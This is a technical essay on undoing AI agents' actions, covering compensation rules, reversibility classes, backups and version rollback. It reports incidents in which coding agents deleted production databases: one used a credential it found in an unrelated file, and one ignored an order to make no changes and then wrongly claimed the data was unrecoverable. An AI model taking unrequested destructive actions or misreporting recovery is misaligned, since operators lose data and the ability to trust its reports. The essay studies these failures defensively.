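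Zhai and colleagues' rule for absorbing a new instruction is more useful. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the instruction, goes back to just before it, compensates for what followed and continues from there. If an accountant asks the invoice agent to pay from a different account, the agent goes back to just before the payment, so it reverses the payment without losing the approval. They prove that the rule minimises the total cost of compensation and lost work, provided that going back further never reduces either cost. But their algorithm cancels actions from the earliest to the latest, which is the opposite of a saga's order, and it does not check whether a later action depends on an earlier one.

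In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 on three simulated tasks, such as planning an event, the rule gave results statistically indistinguishable from starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. Each simulated tool came with a correct class label, so the experiment did not test what happens when a label is wrong.

Correct labels are hard to produce. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. It lists 333 tools as having no effect. Of the other 203, it lists 115 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools that included all 31. Of the 148 he rated, he gave 75 the same label as the registry, 67 a more severe one and six a milder one. He rated only two tools as restorable.

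Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed, so the review was not independent and cannot establish which set of labels is right. But the disagreements show where the definitions leave room for judgement, mainly over who may carry out the recovery and whether anyone outside might have noticed the change.

### What makes an inverse usable

An undo command may exist but be useless to the agent. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: there is a complete record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the others.

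Authority depends on who is acting. If the invoice agent is allowed to make payments but only the finance director is allowed to recall them, a payment is R3 for the agent and might be R2 for the director. Giving the agent the director's authority would make its mistakes easier to reverse, but it would also let the agent recall correct payments.

Compensation also costs money, and the company must be able to limit the amount in advance. A fixed cancellation fee meets that condition, but a refund in a foreign currency may not, because the exchange rate can change between the payment and the refund.

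Inverses can also expire, and the registry lets a tool's entry state how long an undo remains available. For the undo to be useful, that period must be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake. If the bank accepts recalls until midnight and the company checks its payments every Monday, the company will find most mistakes too late to recall the payment.

Disclosure is the hardest condition to check, because even an action that appears only to read can pass information on. An agent that fetches a web page may put confidential data into the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that treats any call able to send data out as R4 once the agent has read something, unless the operator has approved the destination. In 29 recorded runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have asked for approval of that action in all 29, while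 a rule that asks before every write would have done so in 18. The guard would have flagged the other 11 only because it treats web requests as possible leaks. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times.

MCP already lets developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive or open to the outside world, but these marks don't record whether another action can undo what the tool did, what that would cost, or how long it remains possible. Waghmare and Sufi converted the marks for 481 tools into their own classes, although no combination of marks could express "compensable", and the result differed from the registry's class in 118 cases.

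### Where the inverse comes from

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) pairs each operation with a compensating one while building the workflow, as in the original sagas. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts a plan, a person validates it, and a model then turns it into code. The code keeps the compensating operations on a stack and, if a step fails, runs them starting with the latest. Someone can therefore inspect the compensating operations before the agent acts. But a model chooses both the compensating tools and their inputs, and SagaLLM has to plan again if events depart from the plan.

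STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, collects the inverses of its actions as it works. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how STRATUS treats each attempted repair as a transaction with its own checkpoint, while a separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken. Under a rule called transactional non-regression, STRATUS keeps or reverses a repair based on a single number for the severity of the fault, so that a failed attempt should not leave the service worse off. The rule suits a cloud service, where engineers already count errors and failed requests. To apply it to the invoice agent, someone would have to decide how many unpaid suppliers are as bad as one paid twice. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on reliability, classifies the rule as a rollback mechanism and notes that evidence for such practices comes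 mainly from code repositories and test environments.

Robust Agent Compensation, or RAC, works from a log instead of a plan. An interceptor sits between an existing agent and its tools and follows this procedure:

1. Before a tool call, write it to the log as pending. Afterwards, mark it as completed or failed and store the result.
2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, wait and try again.
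3. If that doesn't work, ask a language model for an alternative tool and try it.
4. If the alternative fails too, reconstruct from the log which actions depended on which, and order them so that each action comes before those it relied on.
5. For each action in that order, find the compensating tool, take its inputs from the logged call and result, and run it.
6. Give the agent a report of what failed and what RAC undid.

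For a flight booking, step 5 finds "cancel flight" and supplies the confirmation number that the airline returned. The link between booking and cancelling can come from the developer's settings or from an annotation that Perera and colleagues propose adding to MCP. If neither provides it, a language model picks the compensating tool. RAC's creators describe it as deterministic, but in most of their tests a model made this choice. Only the logging and the order are independent of the model.

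The procedure has two gaps that matter for the invoice agent. If a compensating action fails, RAC reports the error and ends the rollback, so any earlier actions remain in place. If RAC finds no compensating tool for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues made this choice because raising an error for every missing compensating tool would block harmless operations such as printing text, but it also means that RAC could skip the email to the supplier without reporting an error.

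Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain LangGraph agent, the same agent given recovery instructions and examples, and SagaLLM, whose code they had to modify to run it. They ran each problem three times, using Gemini 2.5 Flash unless stated otherwise. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks. SagaLLM reached 97%, 98% and 100%, and the plain agent 82%, 90% and 45%. The benchmark also counts declining a task as success if the agent leaves no side effects. In telecom, SagaLLM completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC completed 99%. RAC used 176,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) and SagaLLM used 100,000.

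The instructions for all these tasks mention the possible failures, so the researchers added three problems with failures that the agent could not expect. The table shows how many of three attempts succeeded.

| Unexpected failure | Model | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
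| A machine breaks down for good | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RAC did worst on the flight problem, the one designed to require undoing several successful actions. With Gemini, it recorded 15 compensations, although a single clean rollback would have needed two cancellations. With the stronger model, it failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to show that stronger models make RAC worse, but the results give little support for relying on it to reverse a chain of bookings. They better support its ability to handle a failure before anything needs undoing. The published figures are also inconsistent in places. For one scheduling problem, one table gives RAC three successes out of three and another gives it one out of three.

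Replanning can multiply side effects. In an additional run of the permanent-breakdown problem without limits on tokens or planning rounds, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. These were simulated, but at a real airline each might have meant a cancellation fee.

### Requiring an inverse before the action

Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a way to undo the action. An expert first uses five relations to describe how each tool's effects can be reversed, and POLAR converts each relation into a score between 0 and 1.

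| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | w |
| The action can be reversed while a stated condition holds | w if it holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly makes up for the action | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an effect on an outside party | 0 |

Here w is the expert's confidence in the description, and loss is a weight for what the compensation leaves behind, such as a fee. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, POLAR checks the relations against the current database and assembles a sequence of inverse steps, π. The score of the sequence is that of its weakest step:

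φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

In the version that Kang and colleagues evaluated, POLAR blocks an action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For the invoice agent's payment, a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 give a score of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so POLAR allows it. The email telling the supplier about the payment affects an outside party and scores 0, so POLAR would block it.

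Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the three τ²-bench domains, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and domain. POLAR raised the average task reward in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 for four models, but fell for the two that had done best without POLAR. On retail tasks, it fell for five models, by as much as 0.24. The actions POLAR blocked most often included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may legitimately want.

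Refusing changes may be enough to explain the airline gains. In another test, POLAR was restricted to exact inverses. The airline domain has none, so POLAR refused almost every change, and the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. The rewards measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and POLAR never carried out an inverse to see whether it worked.

RAC treats an action without a known inverse as harmless, so the agent can keep working but may leave unrecorded effects. POLAR makes the opposite assumption and blocks the action. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts unknown tools in R4, where the default is to ask a person for approval. This is the better choice for the invoice agent if unknown actions are rare enough for that person to read the requests.

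### When undoing causes new damage

An undo operation that works in isolation can destroy changes someone else has made since the original action. Waghmare and Sufi had a simulated agent edit a file, added a colleague's later change to another paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the file, this removed both edits. A merge that compared the three versions of the text removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

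The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but erased the new row. A test that compares only the states before and after would count this as a perfect recovery.

A conditional inverse avoids some of this damage. To reverse a changed value, the agent tells the database to restore the old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this restored the old value when others had edited different rows and changed nothing when they had edited the same row. The edits came one after another, so the tests did not cover someone else's edit during the undo.

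Such guards protect a record but not the decisions that other people or agents have based on it. Suppose a second agent manages the company's cash and moves money between accounts after seeing the invoice agent's ledger entry. If the invoice agent then reverses the entry, the transfer may no longer make sense. Perera and colleagues recognise that recovery has to find such dependencies. But RAC can reconstruct them only from calls that pass through its interceptor, so its log will not include the actions of an agent that belongs to the supplier.

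Even without interference, undoing an action may only bring back something close to the original state. Waghmare and Sufi found that undoing a commit in Git, the version-control system, normally restored everything they measured, but if a merge was in progress, it lost the markers that recorded the merge. Their registry had listed the commit as restorable without mentioning this exception.

A model that classifies actions can also miss an effect because it is optional. During the registry review, an AI assistant rated a tool that searches a web page as having no effect, overlooking a setting that writes the results to a file. Tool names and typical uses are therefore a poor basis for classifying actions, and the rules have to examine the actual inputs. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier does this, and it chose the expected class in all 738 checks. However, the researchers derived the expected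 answers from the same rules, so the checks confirm that the code follows the rules but not that the rules assign the right classes.

### Rollback as a shared service

So far, the agent or its operator has reversed the action. Chan and colleagues propose shared infrastructure that would let the parties receiving agents' actions, such as banks and platforms, reverse them on request. It would include the means of reversal and a standard way to request it. Banks and social media companies already have procedures for reversing actions, but agents could increase the number of requests and create a need for reversal in areas that have no such procedures.

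A third party can sometimes undo an action that the agent cannot. If one agent spreads a malicious message that hijacks others, the operator of the messaging channel can remove the message everywhere. Two companies could also agree that an independent monitor may cancel a deal between their agents if one agent has manipulated the other. Chan and colleagues expect rollbacks to be useful even if few organisations adopt them, unlike a communication standard, which needs users on both sides.

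Those who would have to reverse an agent's actions may object. An online shop cannot plan its stock if customers' agents cancel orders at unpredictable rates, and someone has to pay to check the requests. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in where the benefits outweigh these costs, as the United States did when it gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent card payments.

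They acknowledge that no service can undo a physical injury caused by a robot, and that prevention or compensation is more appropriate in such cases. They also list leaked information among the unintended actions that a rollback process might address, but under Waghmare and Sufi's definition, a leak is beyond recovery once an outsider has received the information.

Easy rollback could also make mistakes more common. Chan and colleagues warn that developers would have less reason to build good oversight and users less reason to watch their agents, because whoever runs the rollback service would bear the losses. They suggest insurance terms, with users paying a premium and bearing part of each loss. They leave open whether access should depend on an agent's measured reliability and how people might abuse the service. For example, a buyer who regrets an order could blame the agent and ask for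 a reversal.

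## Backups that the agent can delete

No command can rebuild a deleted database from an empty disk, so the records can be restored only from a copy that someone made earlier.

Suppose the invoice agent deletes the company's ledger. The accounts department can restore it only if a copy exists, and not every service makes one automatically. The copy must also be recent, because the restored ledger will lack any entries made after it. But if nobody notices the damage at once, the company may need an older copy, made before the damage. The cloud platform Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists daily backups kept for six days, weekly backups kept for 27 days and monthly backups kept for 89 days, and customers choose which to switch on. If a company chose only daily backups and discovers that its ledger is corrupted a week after the damage, it has no good copy left.

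Someone must also be able to restore the copy, which requires a complete file and staff with the right passwords. Finally, the action or login that destroys the ledger must not be able to destroy the copy. A broken disk rarely damages a backup on another disk, but a delete command can erase anything its credential permits it to. This is harder to guarantee with agents, because they can find and use credentials that nobody meant them to have.

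### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it kept its database on Railway. On the afternoon of 24 April, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by the company's founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which the company uses for testing. The agent was working in the programming tool Cursor and running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

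The agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk that holds a service's data. This required an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests to Railway, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes.

The agent then sent a single request with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume contained the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using, and its backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

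The newest backup PocketOS could still find was three months old. The company restored it and began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

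### What Railway recovered

Crane published that account on 25 April, before the recovery. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the next day that Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, learning of the problem. Cooper gave Leib the same figure. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab said the customer was back "with all their data".

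Railway probably recovered the missing three months of data, since the customer and the provider agree that it did. No outsider appears to have checked whether every record came back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says only "apparently in full". Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, calls the loss permanent, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the recent data. Both describe the situation in Crane's first post and do not mention the later recovery, so they are probably out of date.

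It is less clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" even for customers who have set up none. He also says the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, whereas Crane believed they were gone. Neither Abdelwahab nor Crane gives the age of the restored copy or explains how PocketOS combined it with bookings that its customers had entered in the meantime.

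Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, Railway had given another customer a very different answer. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume through the same API call and asked whether Railway had any copy. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. Perhaps no usable copy existed, or perhaps support staff did not normally offer one. Either way, a customer could not have counted on recovering data from a disaster backup.

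### The agent's error and the platform's design

The agent made a serious error. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it used a token meant for another purpose without checking what the volume contained. When Crane asked it to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. The agent wrote the explanation afterward, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

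The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a Git command, so the rule did not strictly cover it. Like any instruction in a prompt, the rule also worked only if the model obeyed it.

The platform's design determined how much damage the error could do. Until that week, a volume deleted in Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but one deleted through the API did not. The backups were on the volume they were supposed to protect. Railway had disclosed this. The day after the deletion, Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The forum post from antjanlaban, which does not report that an agent was involved, shows that the same API call could destroy a customer's data.

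Crane wrote that Railway did not let customers limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that Railway had not made this choice obvious. As he describes them, these limits restrict which systems a token can reach but not which operations it can perform, so a token limited to the production environment could still have deleted the production database. To prevent that, PocketOS would have needed a token that could only change domains, or would have had to keep the token where the agent could not read it.

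PocketOS was also partly responsible, because it left the token in a file the agent could open and kept no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Such a copy would not have prevented the deletion, but the company could have restored it on Friday afternoon without waiting for anyone.

### When the agent is wrong about recovery

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service for building software through conversation, deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, a business community founded by Jason Lemkin. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent not to make any changes.

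In a post of 19 July, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that Replit's agent had then told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He continued, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." SaaStr's own account also reports that the rollback worked, and adds that the agent's false statement nearly prevented the recovery.

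Reports differ on who restored the data. Fortune (2025) writes that Lemkin did it himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin may have used Replit's rollback function, which would make both accounts true.

SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. This lack of access is enough to explain the mistake. The Stack (2025) quotes the documentation, which lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Replit later gave the agent access to the documentation.

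An agent can also report damage that never happened. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) complained that Railway's own assistant claimed to have erased a volume. An automated reply said the screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so the data should still be there. The customer never confirmed this, so the case is weak evidence.

An agent's statement about whether data can be recovered is therefore not evidence either way. The agent usually cannot see the provider's backup storage, and it sounds equally confident whether or not it has checked. In the Replit case, the agent wrongly said the data could not be recovered, and Lemkin could discover the error by trying the rollback. The opposite error is more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly assumes a backup exists may go ahead with a deletion, and a person who reads its assurance may approve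 it. Before approving, that person should look for the backup in the storage system and confirm that someone has restored one like it.

Dashboards and support staff can also be wrong about whether backups are available. PocketOS's backups looked unavailable, but according to Railway they still existed. After a deletion, it makes sense to stop anything that might overwrite the remaining data, check with the provider, and try restoring to a separate location.

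### Two unconfirmed cases

In September 2026, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported a developer's claim that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, and nobody has confirmed it.

A case in October is better documented, except for the role of AI. The Swedish edition of the TV show *The Challenge* lost the finished edit of a whole season weeks before broadcast. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. The programme director said the backup system had failed. The raw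 footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again. If an agent deleted the edit, the case resembles PocketOS, but the backup failure would have mattered just as much if a person had deleted it by mistake.

These reports show how a deletion can happen and which assumptions fail, but not how often. Nobody has published the number of agents that work with production databases and delete nothing, so we cannot calculate a rate. A company that restores its data in ten minutes also has less reason to tell the press than a founder whose customers cannot work. Incident databases have the same gaps and sometimes add errors. For example, the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although the founder says Railway restored the data.

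### Separate credentials

The most direct protection is to give the agent a credential that cannot delete backups, and to store any credential that can delete them where the agent cannot find it. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, since staff have more tokens to manage and someone has to carry out legitimate deletions by hand. As the PocketOS token shows, people will use one broad token for everything if that is easiest.

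Separating backups from the database is easy to get wrong. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide to protecting a common type of database, recommends a scheduled program that exports the database to a storage bucket every night. It says this copy will survive anything that happens to the project, but its instructions create the bucket inside the same project. An agent with a token for the whole account might be able to delete both. The guide also suggests that the program remove old exports, which requires a credential that can delete backups. Storing the bucket with another provider would protect it from the account token, but an agent with the program's credential could still delete the backups.

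A second provider also protects against the first one's mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a fund worth $124 billion. Copying the data to another region did not protect it, and only a backup with a third party saved it. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. A company with its database and all its backups on Railway would probably have had to wait for Railway to come back before it could reach either.

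### Delayed deletion

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and to the backups stored on the volume. Deleted data can now be restored for two days, so a deletion on Friday evening could still become permanent before staff return on Monday. The credential that requests a deletion must also not be able to skip the delay.

Deleted data takes up storage until the delay ends, and the delay can confuse whoever requested the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon deleted a volume, saw that it was still listed, concluded that the command had failed and kept repeating it. An agent might do the same, or look for a more forceful command.

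Such a command may exist. A reply to muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026) explains that the delay applies when a customer deletes a volume but not when they wipe it, which empties the volume and leaves it in place. The delay also doesn't cover commands run inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad lost data to such a command and asked for the same help as PocketOS. The accepted answer was that Railway's safeguards covered only the deletion of the volume itself. The table summarises what would restore the data.

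| What the agent does | 48-hour delay | Backup on the same volume | Export stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the volume | Yes, for 48 hours | No, it goes with the volume | Yes, up to the last export |
| Wipes the volume | No | No, it goes with the data | Yes, up to the last export |
| Deletes tables inside the database | No | Yes, up to the last backup | Yes, up to the last export |

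Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which keeps a continuous record of changes and can return a database to the minute before a mistake. Railway explains that switching the feature off for a database on a single server deletes the record by default, once someone has reviewed and applied the change. An agent allowed to apply changes could therefore remove this protection too.

### Copies that nobody can alter

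Some storage services can lock a copy for a fixed period, such as 30 days, and reject every request to change or delete it during that time. This protects the copy even if the agent obtains an administrator's credentials, as long as no administrator can lift the lock early. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a related design that stores backups in vaults separate from the volume and includes ways to prevent their deletion.

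The company has to pay for every locked copy until the lock expires. At Railway's bucket price of $0.015 per gigabyte a month, thirty daily exports of 100 gigabytes would cost $45 a month, which is little compared with a lost weekend of bookings. More awkwardly, the lock also preserves data the company wants to remove, such as the details of a customer who has asked for erasure. Locking also does not correct errors in the copies. If an agent has been writing wrong amounts into the ledger for a month, all thirty copies may contain them.

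### Restore tests

Railway's guide warns that "a backup you have never restored is unverified". Its test loads an export into a temporary database, compares the number of rows in each table with production and checks a few recent records by hand. The tester notes how long the restore took and how old the export was. The company can use these figures to estimate how long it would be without its data and how much it would lose.

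The test takes staff time and temporary storage, and it can do damage if done carelessly. Railway's backup guide warns that restoring an older backup of a volume removes any newer ones, while its general documentation on backups says they remain on the previous volume. Testing in a temporary database avoids this risk. But customers who follow the guide create that database on the production server, so the test shows only that the export loads, not that the company could rebuild after losing the server or its Railway account. To test that, someone has to restore the export on a different system, using only the passwords and files that would survive the loss.

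## Returning to an earlier version of a module or model

Restoring a damaged database does little good if the module that damaged it is still running. The company also has to restore a version of the module that worked, which is quick only if it has kept that version and its dependencies.

### The registry, the binding and the retained copy

A version registry lists every version of each module. An entry might hold the version's number, a hash of its files (a short fingerprint that changes if the files change), its test results, and a status such as "in test", "live" or "withdrawn". A separate setting, the active binding, determines which version runs by linking a role in the agent system to one registry entry, for example the invoice reader to version 2. When a run starts, the runtime looks up the binding and loads that version.

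To roll back, an operator points the binding at version 1. The runtime checks the stored copy of version 1 against its hash and loads it for the next run. If someone deleted the copy to save space, the registry still lists version 1, but the runtime can't load it. Runs already under way have version 2 in memory and will finish with it unless the operator stops them. A single change takes effect everywhere only if every machine reads the same binding. If eight servers each have their own copy of the module, the operator has to make eight changes and may miss one.

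Keeping just the previous version may not be enough. If each new invoice reader is slightly worse than the last at handling rare currencies, no single update looks bad enough to reject, but after ten updates the previous version is almost as poor as the current one. Lonkar therefore compares each new version with a fixed reference version, using capabilities that the company has chosen to protect. If the company later replaces the reference, a further test compares the new reference with the old one. This limits the total loss:

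Q(A) − Q(A₀) ≥ −(ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ)

Q is the average score on a protected capability, from 0 to 1. A is the current version and A₀ is the original reference. The company tolerates a loss of up to ε between the current reference and the current version, and up to ρ at each of the k replacements of the reference. With ε at 0.03 and four replacements at 0.02 each, the current version may score up to 0.11 below the original. This limit holds at a confidence level chosen in advance, and only while the scoring and the mix of tasks stay the same. A possible loss of that size is a good reason to keep the original reference in working order as well as the previous version.

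### Withdrawing a version completely or partly

An operator who finds a fault in version 2 can remove that version immediately so that no run can load it. This is the right response when the fault may already be costing money, as with the invoice reader that turns 1250,00 euros into 125,000. But after the removal, engineers can no longer observe the fault on new invoices.

When version 2 is demoted to test status, it stops doing live work but keeps running on copies of real invoices. Its output goes to a log, where engineers can compare it with version 1's. Engineers call this shadow mode, and Lonkar suggests it for trying out changes to agents that can modify records. The operator also has to withdraw version 2's live credentials, because a test version that still has the bank login can still make payments.

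Operators can also keep version 2 live but restrict it to lower-risk work. Lonkar lists possible limits for a canary, a trial in which a new version handles a small share of live tasks: the share of requests, the users, the tools, the number of tool calls, the data, the running time and the budget. The same limits can restrict a faulty version, provided the fault does not affect the limit itself. Restricting the faulty invoice reader to invoices under 500 euros would be unsafe because it misreads amounts. If it made the opposite mistake, it would read 125.000 (125 thousand) as 125 and accept the invoice. It would be safer to have other code check each supplier against a permitted list. Both versions then run side by side, and if they share a memory, each must be able to read what the other writes.

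### What has to return with the old version

Lonkar argues that rollback should be a tested procedure, and that an informal instruction to restore an earlier prompt is not enough. The proposed recovery package contains the earlier configuration, the memory formats it can read, the versions of its tools and APIs, feature flags (settings that switch functions on or off), the routing state, and any migration steps. Omitting one of these could affect the invoice agent in the following ways.

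| Left at the new version | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The prompt refers to a "payment reference" that the old invoice reader does not extract |
| Tools and interfaces | The old module sends payment requests in a form that the new bank tool rejects |
| Permissions | The old module keeps wider access that the company granted only for the new one |
| Routing and flags | Some invoices still go to the new version, or switch on the wrong function in the old one |
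| Memory format | The old module cannot find the supplier's account number |

A rollback should not always restore earlier permissions. If the company has since withdrawn the agent's right to make instant transfers, restoring the old configuration would give that right back. Ding and colleagues propose a rule called authority monotonicity, under which a stored permission may narrow over time but may never silently widen again. If applied to rollback, this rule would give the old version only the former permissions that are still valid.

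Lonkar used a simulation to test the earlier decision of whether to adopt an update, but did not test the recovery package. In each condition, a script generated 3,000 campaigns of ten proposed updates, each update equally likely to help or harm. A harmful update lowered true performance by 0.10. In the most misleading condition, the evaluator overstated every update's effect by 0.25, so a harmful update appeared to gain 0.15 and cleared the threshold of 0.05. A rule that relied on the evaluator accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns.

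Lonkar's rule estimates the overstatement from a separate sample and subtracts it, and it accepted no harmful updates. With 5,000 observations per sample, it also rejected between 24% and 47% of the helpful ones. When the overstatement estimated from the separate sample was only 0.05, the rule also failed and accepted a harmful update in every campaign. A better adoption rule may reduce how often a company needs to roll back. *Governed Capability Evolution* measured a separate question, whether the rollback works.

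### When the old version cannot read the memory

Suppose version 1 of the invoice agent's memory module keeps one account number for each supplier. On 1 October the company installs version 2, which replaces the number with a list of accounts, each with its source and the dates it was valid. Version 2 converts the existing records and deletes the old field. On 8 October the company discovers a fault and points the binding back at version 1, which looks for a field that no longer exists. If version 1 stops with an error, the company loses some time. If it treats every supplier as new and takes the account number from the invoice, the agent will pay a forged invoice.

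Lonkar mentions two remedies, a snapshot and a reversible migration. A snapshot is a copy of the memory from just before the upgrade. Restoring it gives version 1 the records it wrote and removes any false ones version 2 added. But the agent loses a week of entries, including notes that it has already paid certain invoices, so someone has to add those notes from the ledger before the agent resumes. If a supplier asked the company on 5 October to erase its details, restoring the snapshot also brings them back.

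A reversible migration consists of two conversion programs. Program u converts version 1's records into version 2's format, and program d converts them back. For every version 1 memory m, the two should satisfy

d(u(m)) = m

so that converting a memory and converting it back changes nothing. This test covers only records that existed before the upgrade. If version 2 has since recorded two valid accounts for one supplier, no version 1 record can represent both, and d has to drop one or fail. The company should therefore also test d on records that version 2 has written itself, and have a person decide about any that do not fit.

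Version 2 could also write every entry in both formats for an overlap period. Version 1 would then have a current memory, and the operator would only have to change the binding. The old format still has room for just one account per supplier, so version 2 needs a rule for choosing which one to write. A crash between the two writes leaves the copies inconsistent unless one database transaction covers both. The overlap must also last longer than it takes to notice a fault. If version 2 had stopped writing the old format after three days, version 1 would have restarted with a memory four days out of date. Once version 1 is running again, it updates only the old format, so a repaired version 2 would later have to import those changes.

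| | Snapshot | Reversible migration | Both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries made since the upgrade | Lost | Kept if the old format can hold them | Kept if the old format can hold them |
| False entries from version 2 | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Work before the upgrade | Copy the memory | Write and test two conversions | Make version 2 write twice |
| Work at the rollback | Load the copy and re-enter the missing week | Run the conversion and check exceptions | Change the binding |

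For the invoice agent, writing both formats is worth the trouble because a missing payment record can lead to a second payment. A snapshot is also easy enough to keep, and it is the only copy here that version 2 could not have introduced errors into.

### What a removed module leaves behind

Removing a faulty module stops it from making new mistakes but does not correct mistakes that other parts of the system have already used. While the faulty invoice reader was live, the agent may have summarised its notes and recorded that a supplier usually charges about 125,000 euros. From that summary it may have learned a skill, such as approving this supplier's invoices of up to 200,000 euros without a warning. It may also have exported the figures to a shared spreadsheet that the cash-management agent reads. All of these remain after the company reinstalls the old reader. Before the fault, a forged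 invoice for 100,000 euros would have been far above the usual amount and would have switched the agent to drafts only, but now it looks normal.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own work, describes how information can gain authority as it moves through a system. An observation can become evidence, then an instruction, and finally a rule of the workflow. A faulty entry may have no effect until a matching task retrieves it, so a few trouble-free runs after a rollback are weak evidence that the error has gone. Chen and colleagues note that one success is enough to show that an attack works, whereas recovery has to cover every relevant place where the error could resurface. They found little evidence on repairing the products of a bad entry, or on whether the error returns once the agent resumes learning.

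Research on persistent agents shows the same imbalance. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored state, 66 with forgetting it and only 27 with any kind of rollback. Those 27 cover three operations: reverting stored facts, compensating for a partly finished task and undoing external effects. Ding and colleagues also compared twelve benchmarks one by one, and none of them scores recovery from a bad memory. The counts cover publications in a selected sample, so they do not measure how many products can roll back.

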